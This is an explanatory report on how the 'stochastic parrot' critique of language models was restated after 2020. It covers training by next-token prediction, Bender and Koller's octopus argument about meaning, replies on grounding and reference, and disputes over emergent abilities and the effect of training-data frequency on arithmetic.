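# How the "stochastic parrot" critique of language models was restated after 2020

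## How language models are trained and what the mimicry critique says

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, given the words before it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Since 2020 critics have argued that such systems reproduce the statistical patterns of text without understanding or reasoning. The best-known statement of this objection comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that joins pieces of text by probability, without reference to meaning. In this report, "mimicry critique" means the whole family of such objections, and a "version" is one specific formulation, with its own claim and consequences. Critics restated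 the objection several times as models improved, and the versions differ enough that evidence against one may not affect another. Much of the difference concerns what training involves.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are split up more. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given any stretch of text, called the context, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

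This example uses the context "thanks for all" and a vocabulary simplified to four words. The probabilities below come from a slightly longer example in the textbook.

| Next word | Probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.17 | 1.77 |
| our | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| of | 0.02 | 3.91 |

Suppose the training text goes on with "the". The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, so here it is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. Had the text gone on with "your", the loss would have been 1.77. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In its general form, as Jurafsky and Martin set it out, cross-entropy compares two whole distributions:

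loss = −Σ y(w) ln p(w), summed over every word w in the vocabulary,

where p is the model's distribution and y the correct one. A real text has just one next word, so y is 1 for that word and 0 for all others, and every term but one drops out.

Training averages this loss over many tokens, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the average. At each position, the model receives the real preceding text as context, regardless of what it predicted earlier. This is called teacher forcing.

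The loss falls whenever the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next word, however it does this. The formula has no term for truth, grammar or meaning. The frequency of a stock phrase may be enough to predict the word after "thanks for all", while a bit of arithmetic helps with "The square root of 4 is". A stereotype about professors helps with "The professor said that" if the training texts share it and mostly continue with "he". We therefore can't tell from the training task alone whether a model has learned phrases, facts, prejudices or procedures, though people on both sides of the argument have inferred more from the task than it supports.

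To produce text, the system randomly draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. The word "stochastic" refers to this random draw. The draw is optional, because a system that always takes the most probable token will give the same text for the same context every time. Randomness is a setting of the last step, and one can infer very little from it about how the probabilities came about.

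### Counting and computing

N-gram language models fit the parrot metaphor almost literally. They count how often each sequence of n words occurs in a body of text and turn the counts into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. The probability of "like" after "I" is zero, because that pair never occurs.

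The main weakness of counting is that many plausible word sequences get a count of zero. In 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant guide in Berkeley, "want" followed "I" 827 times. But when the textbook selects eight words that go together, half of their 64 possible pairs never occur in those sentences. Longer sequences are even more likely to be missing, because people constantly produce new sentences and even the whole web is too small to count them. N-gram models therefore usually use only the previous few words, and their output loses coherence. A three-word model of Jane Austen's writing produced "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed".

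Most large language models instead use the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the standard architecture. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. It passes the vectors through many layers, which combine information from across the context, and computes next-token probabilities from the result. The vectors it produces along the way are the model's internal states. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings, such as "hard" and "difficult", which both appear near "decision" and "steep hill". A transformer that has seen "hard decision" can therefore give "difficult decision" a sensible probability even if that phrase never appeared in its training text, whereas a bigram counter would give it zero.

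This difference is real, but it doesn't refute the critics, because transformers can also memorise long passages word for word, and a single good answer doesn't show whether the model memorised it. It is even harder to tell with large models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a philosophical paper on what such models learn from text, describes the loss as depending in an almost law-like way on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation used. That relationship holds for average loss over text and doesn't predict which tasks a model with a given loss can do.

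### From text predictor to chatbot

In pre-training, a model learns to predict a large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In a 2026 column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It continued the sentence with an invented politician who was "the first president ever to resign under fire". The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives one prompt to two versions of a larger and more recent model, Ministral-3-8B, and the base version also treats the user's question as text to continue.

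Everything after pre-training goes by the name of post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages:

- In instruction tuning, the model trains on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but only the tokens of the response count towards it.
- In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less so.
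- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics, and training favours the attempts that come out right.

Training heavily on checked answers produces a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such models are also trained a good deal on human preferences.

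"Next-word predictor" exactly describes a model in pre-training, which learns to predict the next word of text that somebody has already written. Instruction tuning uses the same method on chosen examples of good answers instead of text from the web. Training on problems with checkable answers doesn't require human text to predict. The model produces its own attempt, a checker scores the result, and reasoning that no person ever wrote can receive the full reward. This kind of training did the most to create the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, and a description that stops at pre-training leaves it out.

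A reader replied under Piper's column that all language models, at every stage, remain next-token predictors, and that almost all of the information is in the base model. The reader is right about the form of the output. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines a language model in the strict sense as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one, and post-training does not change that. But after reinforcement learning, a token's probability determines how often the system will write it and no longer estimates what some author would have written. Shanahan, whose earlier paper many readers took as a put-down of the technology, now prefers to say that tasks are "cast as" next-token prediction, and regrets having written "reduced to".

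In theory, an output format of one token at a time does not limit what a language model can learn. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) gives a mathematical argument that simple next-token predictors can learn virtually any function from suitable data, though it does not show that web text is suitable. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a planning task on which a next-token predictor fails even after training on many examples of that task. The paper attributes the failure to the training method, not the transformer. Together, the two results suggest that the training objective may be a limitation but the output format is not, which is a much narrower criticism than "it only predicts the next word".

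### Too close to the training data, or too far from it

A test score means little without knowing how the questions relate to the model's training data. Test questions or their answers can easily end up in that data, a problem called contamination, because developers train on the web and many tests are posted there. One of these is MMLU, a widely used set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. A contaminated score overstates ability because the model may be reproducing an answer it appears to have worked out. Jurafsky and Martin recommend that developers publish their training data, or at least report how much it overlaps with particular tests. Companies with closed models mostly do neither, so outsiders often have to write new questions and hope that the training data contained nothing too similar.

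Out-of-distribution questions, at the other end, are unlike the training data in a specified respect. A sum might be longer than any in the training data, a puzzle might have an altered rule, or a question might concern events after training ended. A model may handle one of these and not another. A critic who calls a failure "out-of-distribution" without saying how the question differs from the training data has therefore not yet made a testable claim. Being out-of-distribution also doesn't explain every failure, since the planning failure in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* occurred on problems of exactly the kind the model had trained on.

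### Meaning, process and behaviour

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all" and that they produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". According to The Argument, he has since promoted the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will transform employment in the short term. His claims about understanding, text production and employment each need separate evidence.

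The claim about understanding concerns meaning, specifically whether any of the model's internal states are about the world outside the text. Critics say this connection, usually called grounding, is missing. Someone can hold this view and still grant that the model answers every question correctly.

The remark about lexical guesses is a claim about how the model computes its output. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) distinguishes this claim from the parrot metaphor and points out that real parrots mimic sounds and do not predict words. It also objects to the word "just". It argues that if a lower-level description is always better, then a language model is only a number cruncher and not a next-token predictor either, so critics need to give a reason for stopping at tokens.

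Knowing a language model's training objective does not establish how it produces its output. Scott Alexander argues this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), using an analogy from evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not working out how to reproduce. His better evidence is a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how Claude predicts line breaks, which is purely a next-token task. They found that the model represents positions in the line as points along twisted curves in a six-dimensional space and, in effect, rotates the curves to compare them. This is unlike looking up word frequencies in a table. The study shows that next-token training can produce an algorithm, but it covers one narrow task and does not show that an algorithm lies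 behind any particular piece of apparent reasoning.

Harper's point about jobs depends on a behavioural claim about what the model will fail to do. This is the easiest of the three claims to check, because it requires no access to the model's internals and no theory of meaning.

In much of the dispute, writers slide from one kind of claim to another. In a passage of *ChatGPT is Bullshit* quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) start from the claim that the model is designed to find a likely continuation and conclude that it has no intention to convey truths. They allow that the chatbot may well be more accurate than chance, because true sentences are often likely ones, so no accuracy score could count against their conclusion. Their premise also fits a base model better than a chatbot whose later training rewarded correct answers, although that training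 alone would not establish an intention. Piper slides in the other direction, starting from behaviour. Claude repaired a video game for her after reading a screenshot of the error message, and she concludes that it is obtuse to deny it any recognisably human kind of smartness. The repair is good evidence about behaviour, but it would not and should not persuade someone whose objection concerns meaning.

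To predict behaviour from a claim about meaning or process, a critic has to add a premise, such as that a system without grounding cannot reason reliably about unfamiliar objects. Testing the prediction therefore tests the claim and the premise together. If the prediction fails, the critic can drop the premise and keep the claim, which is one way a new version of the critique replaces an old one.

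### What makes a version testable

To be testable, a version of the mimicry critique must specify in advance a result that would count against it. Philosophers of science disagree about how much weight a single failed prediction should carry, but this requirement is modest. Four questions show whether a version meets it: what result it rules out, how someone could observe that result, whether the critic stated the threshold beforehand, and which rival account predicts otherwise.

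A deliberately simple version of the critique is that language models add numbers only by recalling sums from their training data. If so, they should not be highly accurate on sums that the data do not contain. One can test this by asking a model to add random pairs of ten-digit numbers without a calculator. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such pairs, so even if every one of Llama's 15 trillion training tokens had been a separate ten-digit sum, the data would cover fewer than one pair in five million. Contamination therefore could not explain high accuracy. If the critic set the threshold at 5 per cent correct, a model that got 90 per cent right would refute this version, whatever one thinks about meaning.

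The rival account is that the model has learned a procedure for carrying digits, and it matters most when the model does badly. If accuracy is high for three-digit sums and collapses for ten-digit ones, that fits the recall account, but it also fits a procedure that produces more errors as sums get longer. The score alone can't distinguish the two accounts, but the errors might. A carrying procedure that sometimes fails should produce answers that are wrong in one or two digits, often next to a missed carry, while under the recall account there is no particular reason for the other digits to be correct.

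## The claim that text alone cannot give a model meaning

In July 2020 two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Other researchers and journalists had begun to write that models such as BERT and GPT-2 understood language. Bender and Koller argued in response that a system trained on text alone cannot learn what the text means, however much text it gets.

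### The argument and its premises

By "form" Bender and Koller mean whatever one can observe of language, such as ink on a page, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, an intent being what a speaker uses an expression to get across. In their notation,

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. To understand an expression is to work back from e to i. When a guest says "It's cold in here", for example, the host has to recover a wish about the window. Intents, on this account, are always about something outside language. The argument then has four steps:

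1. Knowing what an expression means requires knowing which intents it can convey, and these concern things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain expressions and no intents.
3. No learner can work out the relation between expressions and intents from expressions alone.
4. A language model therefore does not learn meaning.

The account of meaning is a definition. People may find it useful or too narrow, but test results can't confirm or refute it. The statement about training data is empirical. It was true of GPT-2 but is false of most current chatbots, which also learn from images. The claim about learners is harder to classify, because Bender and Koller present it as something one can know without experiments, while their opponents treat it as an open question about what a learning algorithm can extract from text.

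*Polly Wants a Better Argument*, by the blogger SE Gyges, goes too far in calling the whole argument circular on the grounds that the conclusion is already in the definitions. The definition and the fact about the data are not enough to establish the conclusion, because a learner can often infer something that its data do not contain. For example, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced the movement. Bender and Koller therefore also need the claim about learners, which they support mainly with a thought experiment.

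### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate uninhabited islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it, the octopus can get by with the kind of praise B used to send. Bender and Koller argue that this works because A reads meaning into the replies. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. They argue that the octopus fails here, because answering would require it to connect the words with actual sticks and bears, as well as to reason and invent.

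The octopus is supposedly unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects or to give useful advice about the bear. Piantadosi and Hill accept that it could not pick out a coconut, since it has never seen one. But advice about the bear is itself text, so we can test whether a system trained only on text can produce it.

Gyges objects that the story persuades because readers picture a real octopus, which is not clever enough to learn the language and would hear at most thousands of messages. He thinks a much smarter creature that lived for a million years and read every text message ever sent would, on the whole, understand the language well. His objection rests on intuition, as the original story does, but it shows how much that story depends on readers picturing a small amount of data, even though the argument is supposed to hold for any amount.

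### A bear and a sum

In appendices to their paper, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help using only sticks to fend off a bear, and printed several of its continuations. These were fluent and roughly on topic, but none would have helped against a bear. GPT-2 also failed to complete the prompt "Three plus five equals" sensibly. Bender and Koller wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond any pure language model. They reasoned that arithmetic problems require a system to interpret words in an external world, in this case the world of numbers.

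The claim about the sum is a testable version of the broader claim, and it was wrong by the time the paper appeared. In May 2020 OpenAI had published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al.), which introduced GPT-3, a much larger model also trained only to predict text. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition in the test, about 80 per cent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones.

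Recall does not explain these scores. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. They also report that the model often got answers wrong because it failed to carry a 1, which suggests it was following an imperfect procedure. In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill cited language models that solved complex quantitative problems.

This result is consistent with Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, since one can still say that GPT-3 only manipulated numerals and had no access to numbers. But it contradicts the additional premise behind their prediction, that a system needs such access to add. Anyone who now says that a task requires grounding has to explain why that task differs from addition.

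The bear is a worse test. It is a single question with no scoring rule. A useless answer counts against a model, but a good one might come from a camping guide, since the web contains plenty of advice about bears. Gyges reports that some text-only models can explain how to build a catapult, but those explanations might also come from existing guides. He also cites an early version of GPT-4, which he says was "supposedly" not trained on images. It worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and putting the laptop on top. That combination is unlikely to be in any guide, though it is only one example. Gyges also mentions tests of everyday physical knowledge, such as how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle, where models choose the right answer in thousands of cases. Together, these results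 make it hard to argue that a system that learns from text cannot give practical advice.

### The parrot of 2021

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" eight months after the octopus paper, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which is mainly about whether language models can be too big. They list models from BERT, with 340 million parameters in 2019, to Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion in 2021. They cite an estimate that training a single model while searching automatically for the best design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also argue that web text over-represents dominant and often hostile viewpoints, and that developers collect more of it than anyone can document. They recommend considering these problems before building a model, and spending more on choosing and describing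 the data.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also describes a risk in how people interpret text. They tend to find meaning in fluent text whether or not anyone meant anything by it, so they may trust a model's output or mistake its prejudices for somebody's considered view. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data.

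The other half of the definition, that the model does this without reference to meaning, comes from the 2020 argument, which the 2021 paper cites but does not argue for again. The claim about stitching is new. Bender and Koller had argued that a language model lacks meaning, and a model could lack meaning in their sense however it computes its text. "Haphazardly stitching together" describes how the model produces that text, even though Bender later said the phrase is not a hypothesis. The octopus thought experiment does not support this description, because an octopus that had worked out elaborate rules of grammar and arithmetic would still lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, having never seen a coconut.

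Bender and colleagues also write that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. In 2021, readers could reasonably take this to mean that there were few such tasks. Models have since succeeded at a great deal of programming and mathematics, and the claim remains true if one counts each new success as a task that form can handle. The warning about readers is better supported, because it depends only on the fact that fluent text can be wrong or prejudiced while sounding as if a responsible person wrote it. A model could produce such text however much it understood.

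### Meaning from relations between words

Piantadosi and Hill, a psychologist and a DeepMind researcher, dispute the definition of meaning. They argue that meaning comes mostly from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. Their main example is the postage stamp. People would still recognise something as a stamp if it were made of glass, were larger than a house, or existed only online, as long as one paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so the set of objects can't determine the concept. Terms such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are also meaningful although there is nothing to point at, and most people who understand that force equals mass times acceleration could not say what mass ultimately is.

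If this is right, text contains a lot of evidence about meaning. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner may be able to work back from the writing to the relations between the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to reconstructing the geometry of a dynamical system with several variables, which can sometimes be done from a series of measurements of just one. They argue that one cannot tell by intuition what a learner can infer from a poor record of a rich process, though they do not claim that such inference always works.

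They also conclude that one can determine whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or training task. Bender and Koller had considered and rejected those internal states because, in their view, a vector without an interpretation is neither a meaning nor an intent.

The postage stamp example shows that reference does not fix the meaning of every word, but not that a system could do without reference for all of them. A person who learns "stamp" through "letter" and "payment" has handled letters and money, and someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of a language they don't know will find only more words they don't know. The same doubt applies to Gyges's examples of concepts that people learn through language, such as habeas corpus and group theory. Piantadosi and Hill's position is fairly modest. They treat reference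 as one optional part of a word's role, accept that the octopus lacks the part of the meaning of "coconut" that concerns appearance, and expect models with senses and agency to have richer meanings. Their remaining disagreement with Bender and Koller, over whether meaning comes in degrees, is about a definition.

### Reference without contact

Another reply accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that each speaker needs a personal connection to the thing referred to. People who have never met the mathematician Peano or visited the Andromeda galaxy can still talk about them because they belong to a community in which those names have a history of use. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen propose that language models may inherit reference in much the same way, since they learn from that community's writing.

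On this view, even the octopus might refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one. The view is weakest in explaining how a word's reference passes from people to a model. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's classic account of names, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Critics who deny that language models have intentions can deny that they have this one, in which case a model's words refer only in the way that the words in a photocopy do. The view is still a good reply to the specific idea that reference requires perception. It has no implications for what a model can do, so no benchmark will decide whether it is right.

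In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors inside a neural network could themselves be about anything, a question long asked about the symbols in symbolic AI. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including sensory contact and links between words, and argue that reference is the one at issue. They draw on theories in which an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and the system's history selected it for doing so. Training on human ratings could supply such a history, because raters reward answers that are true of the world, and this changes the states that produced the answers. This argument depends on raters checking the facts, since training would select for confident prose if they rewarded that instead.

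### Colours and compass points

According to the survey, Ellie Pavlick considers the question empirical and thinks researchers should look for the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Piantadosi and Hill cite one such study, by Abdou and colleagues (2021), which found that a text-only model recovers much of the geometry of colour space, so that its internal distances between colour words resemble the distances between the colours.

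In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Pavlick showed language models a few examples that linked a word such as "left" to a position in a small grid. They then tested whether the models could apply a related word, such as "right", that was not in the examples. They did the same with colours. The smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 learned the words in the examples and extended the mapping to several others.

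A small calculation shows why a model that has learned how words relate can need only a few examples to connect them to the world. Suppose a model has learned from text only that north is opposite south and east is opposite west. There are 24 ways to assign the four words to the four points of the compass, and 8 of them respect those opposites. Showing the model which way is north leaves 2. Showing it east as well leaves 1, which also determines south and west. A model that had learned nothing about the relations would need to be shown at least three of the four directions.

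This evidence suggests that the claim that no learner can get from expressions to what lies outside them is only partly right. Text seems to give the model much of the structure, but connecting that structure to the world takes something else, though perhaps not much. An important limitation is that Patel and Pavlick drew their grid worlds in text and gave their colours as numerical codes. A critic can therefore rightly object that the model worked only with form, mapping one set of symbols onto another. Even so, the model must have learned the relations between directions from somewhere.

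It is less clear whether structure alone could ever be enough. Piantadosi and Hill mention that researchers have aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them, without giving the system any matched word pairs. Gyges adds Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that the internal representations of text-only and image-only models become more alike as the models improve. He presents this as refuting the parrot description. Huh and colleagues are more careful. Their alignment score reaches about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot.

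### Images, code and Bender's concession

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller allow that a model could conceivably learn meaning if its training paired text with other data, "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". They argue that a model trained on Java programs, without any data from running them, could not learn what the programs do. But they acknowledge that a collection of code may include unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should return for a given input. These would give the model partial grounding, from which it could conceivably learn the meaning of Java.

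The 2021 paper defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings. Gyges argues that if the critique covers only such systems, it no longer covers the leading models, which are also trained on images and with reinforcement learning on code and checked answers. If critics apply it to those models anyway, he argues, they go beyond its premises. He also says the current models have access to meaning by the 2020 paper's own standard.

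He is right about Java, where programs mostly refer to other parts of a computer. But running millions of programs doesn't necessarily teach a model anything about coconuts. The exception applies to one domain at a time, while the phrase "access to meaning" suggests a single threshold.

In May 2026 Bender conceded that models that learn from images together with text can meet the 2020 definition, though only in a very thin way. She gave up the empirical premise for those models but kept the definition, and the original argument about text-only models is unchanged. The word "thin" has a basis in the 2020 wording about extent. On Bender and Koller's account, what an expression means is the purpose a person has in using it. A captioned photograph of a coconut shows what coconuts look like but little of why a person might mention one, whether to offer food or to warn somebody under a tree.

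Still, the concession turns an all-or-nothing claim into one about quantity. The 2020 conclusion was that a certain class of systems could learn no meaning at all. The claim is now that current models have only a little, but neither the definition nor the octopus thought experiment provides a way to measure how much. Mollo and Millière reject the standard altogether. They argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. On their view, a text-only chatbot might have reference after training on human ratings, while a model that also takes pictures might not.

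### Where linguists stand

In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models have learned a good deal of real grammar, but they decline to judge whether the models understand or refer. In a reply published with the article and some 25 commentaries, they go further and write that it is hard to maintain that the leading models do not understand language at all. They point to the long and coherent conversations people can now have with the models, but this is evidence about behaviour and does not address Bender and Koller's definition.

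Much of the exchange concerns grammar. Bolhuis and colleagues, whom the reply quotes, call language models "useless for linguistics" because they model the probabilities of word strings, whereas human language comes from an internal system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system that learns from strings need not represent only strings, just as children who learn from sound learn more than sound. This argument works well for grammar but less well for meaning, because children hear speech while watching what the speakers are doing, which gives them the kind of data that Bender and Koller say a text-only model lacks.

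Linguists disagree about what a theory of meaning should cover. In the distributional tradition, the contexts in which a word occurs make up at least part of its meaning. Capone and Lenci's commentary describes language models as the most advanced product of that approach. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of "fire", whose vector inside a model differs slightly in every sentence, with campfires in one cluster and burning buildings in another. Goodale and Mascarenhas defend formal semantics, which studies how the meanings of parts combine into the meaning of a sentence. They say that it has never explained much about the meanings of content words, and they regard this as a virtue. Their approach leaves the octopus's trouble with "coconut" largely outside the theory.

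The commentaries closest to Bender and Koller's view focus on communication. Bunzeck and colleagues object that language models find patterns in language use without taking part in any interaction, and Culbertson and colleagues argue that the need to communicate helps keep human languages functional. Futrell and Mahowald largely agree, and write that there is "something off" about learning from co-occurrence alone, without communicative goals. But they regard this as a limitation of pre-training, and expect that training on human feedback and on tasks with other agents can overcome it.

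## Emergent abilities and the claim that models recombine what they have read

A description that fits a small language model may not fit a large one. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks that larger models could do and smaller ones apparently could not do at all. If new abilities appear in this way, it is harder to argue that a large model only stitches phrases together as a small one does, with more phrases to draw on. Sceptics attributed these jumps in performance to how the tasks were scored, to examples in the prompt, or to how often the training data mentioned the things in the question.

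### Abilities that small models lack

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. When they plot scores against the amount of computation used in training, scores for an emergent ability stay near the level of guessing over several orders of magnitude, then climb well above it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Other examples include unscrambling the letters of a word, answering questions in Persian, and Patel and Pavlick's test with compass directions. Some prompting methods show the same pattern. Asking for a chain of thought improved answers only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

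A language model's failure on a task does not necessarily show a permanent limit. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, where a model must judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3 with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

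Still, a jump in performance is little evidence of how a model does a task. Wei and colleagues point out that more parameters probably allow better memorisation, so a model might fail at Persian trivia until it is big enough to store the facts. They also warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data may lower it.

### Smooth progress behind a sudden jump

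Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the researcher's choice of metric creates most of the jumps. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and a point requires every token to be right. If errors are independent, then

probability of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L.

For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

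| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors per answer and adds 11 points to the score, while going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes only one and a half errors but adds 49 points. Small tests make the start of the curve look even flatter, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

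The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because one missed carry can spoil the neighbouring digit. But their predictions held up in tests on the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same arithmetic answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the strict metric. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. Their most persuasive demonstration uses small image networks, whose abilities are not usually considered mysterious. A network that gradually improves at reading handwritten digits seems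 to acquire the ability suddenly if it is scored only on whether it reads a whole set of them correctly.

The large models still add better than the small ones on every metric, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. The jump may also matter in practice, since a ten-digit total with one wrong digit is useless to a bank. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the choice of metric depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. Smooth progress is not evidence for or against the mimicry critique, because one would expect it both from a system that memorises more and more sums and from one that carries digits more and more reliably.

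The choice of metric does not explain every case of apparent emergence. Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring can hide gradual improvement, and had found such improvement in six BIG-Bench tasks, but they considered this an incomplete explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test at successive points in training. Performance improved only after the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain value, even when the score was the probability of the right answer, which can rise gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several continuous measures that change abruptly at the same time, although in small models. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that metrics account for some reported cases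 but not others, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

### Learning from the prompt

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, combined with memory and knowledge of language. They argue that instruction tuning lets a model use the same capacity when the prompt gives an instruction but no examples. They conclude that making models bigger is unlikely by itself to produce emergent reasoning, and they doubt that it will end hallucination or the need for carefully worded prompts.

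This prediction is hard to judge because it concerns size "by itself", and developers have changed much more than size since then. The explanation also leaves in-context learning itself to be explained. To learn from a prompt, a model has to infer a rule from a few cases and apply it to a new one. If it does this well with rules it hasn't seen, calling the result "just in-context learning" does little to make it less impressive. If it only recognises which familiar task the examples belong to, the label is fair. So the argument depends on how unfamiliar the rule can be before the model fails.

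### Common numbers and rare ones

If a model has learned to multiply, it should multiply 23 about as accurately as 24. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters whose training data are public. They counted how often each number occurs in those data, then subtracted the model's accuracy on the rarest tenth of numbers from its accuracy on the most common tenth.

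With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 per cent of multiplications right, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for numbers common in its training data than for rare ones. For addition, it got 88 per cent right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers generally occurred millions of times, so the gap was not due to a near absence of those numbers from the data. The rarity of GPT-3's test sums in its training data is therefore weaker evidence against the recombination claim than it seemed, since accuracy may depend on those data even if the exact sum never occurs there.

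In a harder variant, Razeghi and colleagues replaced the plus sign with "#", so the model had to infer from the examples that "#" meant "plus". Accuracy fell to 8 per cent with two examples and reached only 26 per cent with sixteen.

Razeghi and colleagues suggest that a gap of zero may be necessary for reasoning, though not sufficient, which makes their version of the mimicry critique one of the few that can be tested. GPT-J met the condition on one task, converting decades to years, where it made almost no mistakes when given eight examples. They suggest that appending a zero is easy enough for the model to generalise, but also that they may have counted the wrong frequencies. Critics could use the second explanation to dismiss almost any good result.

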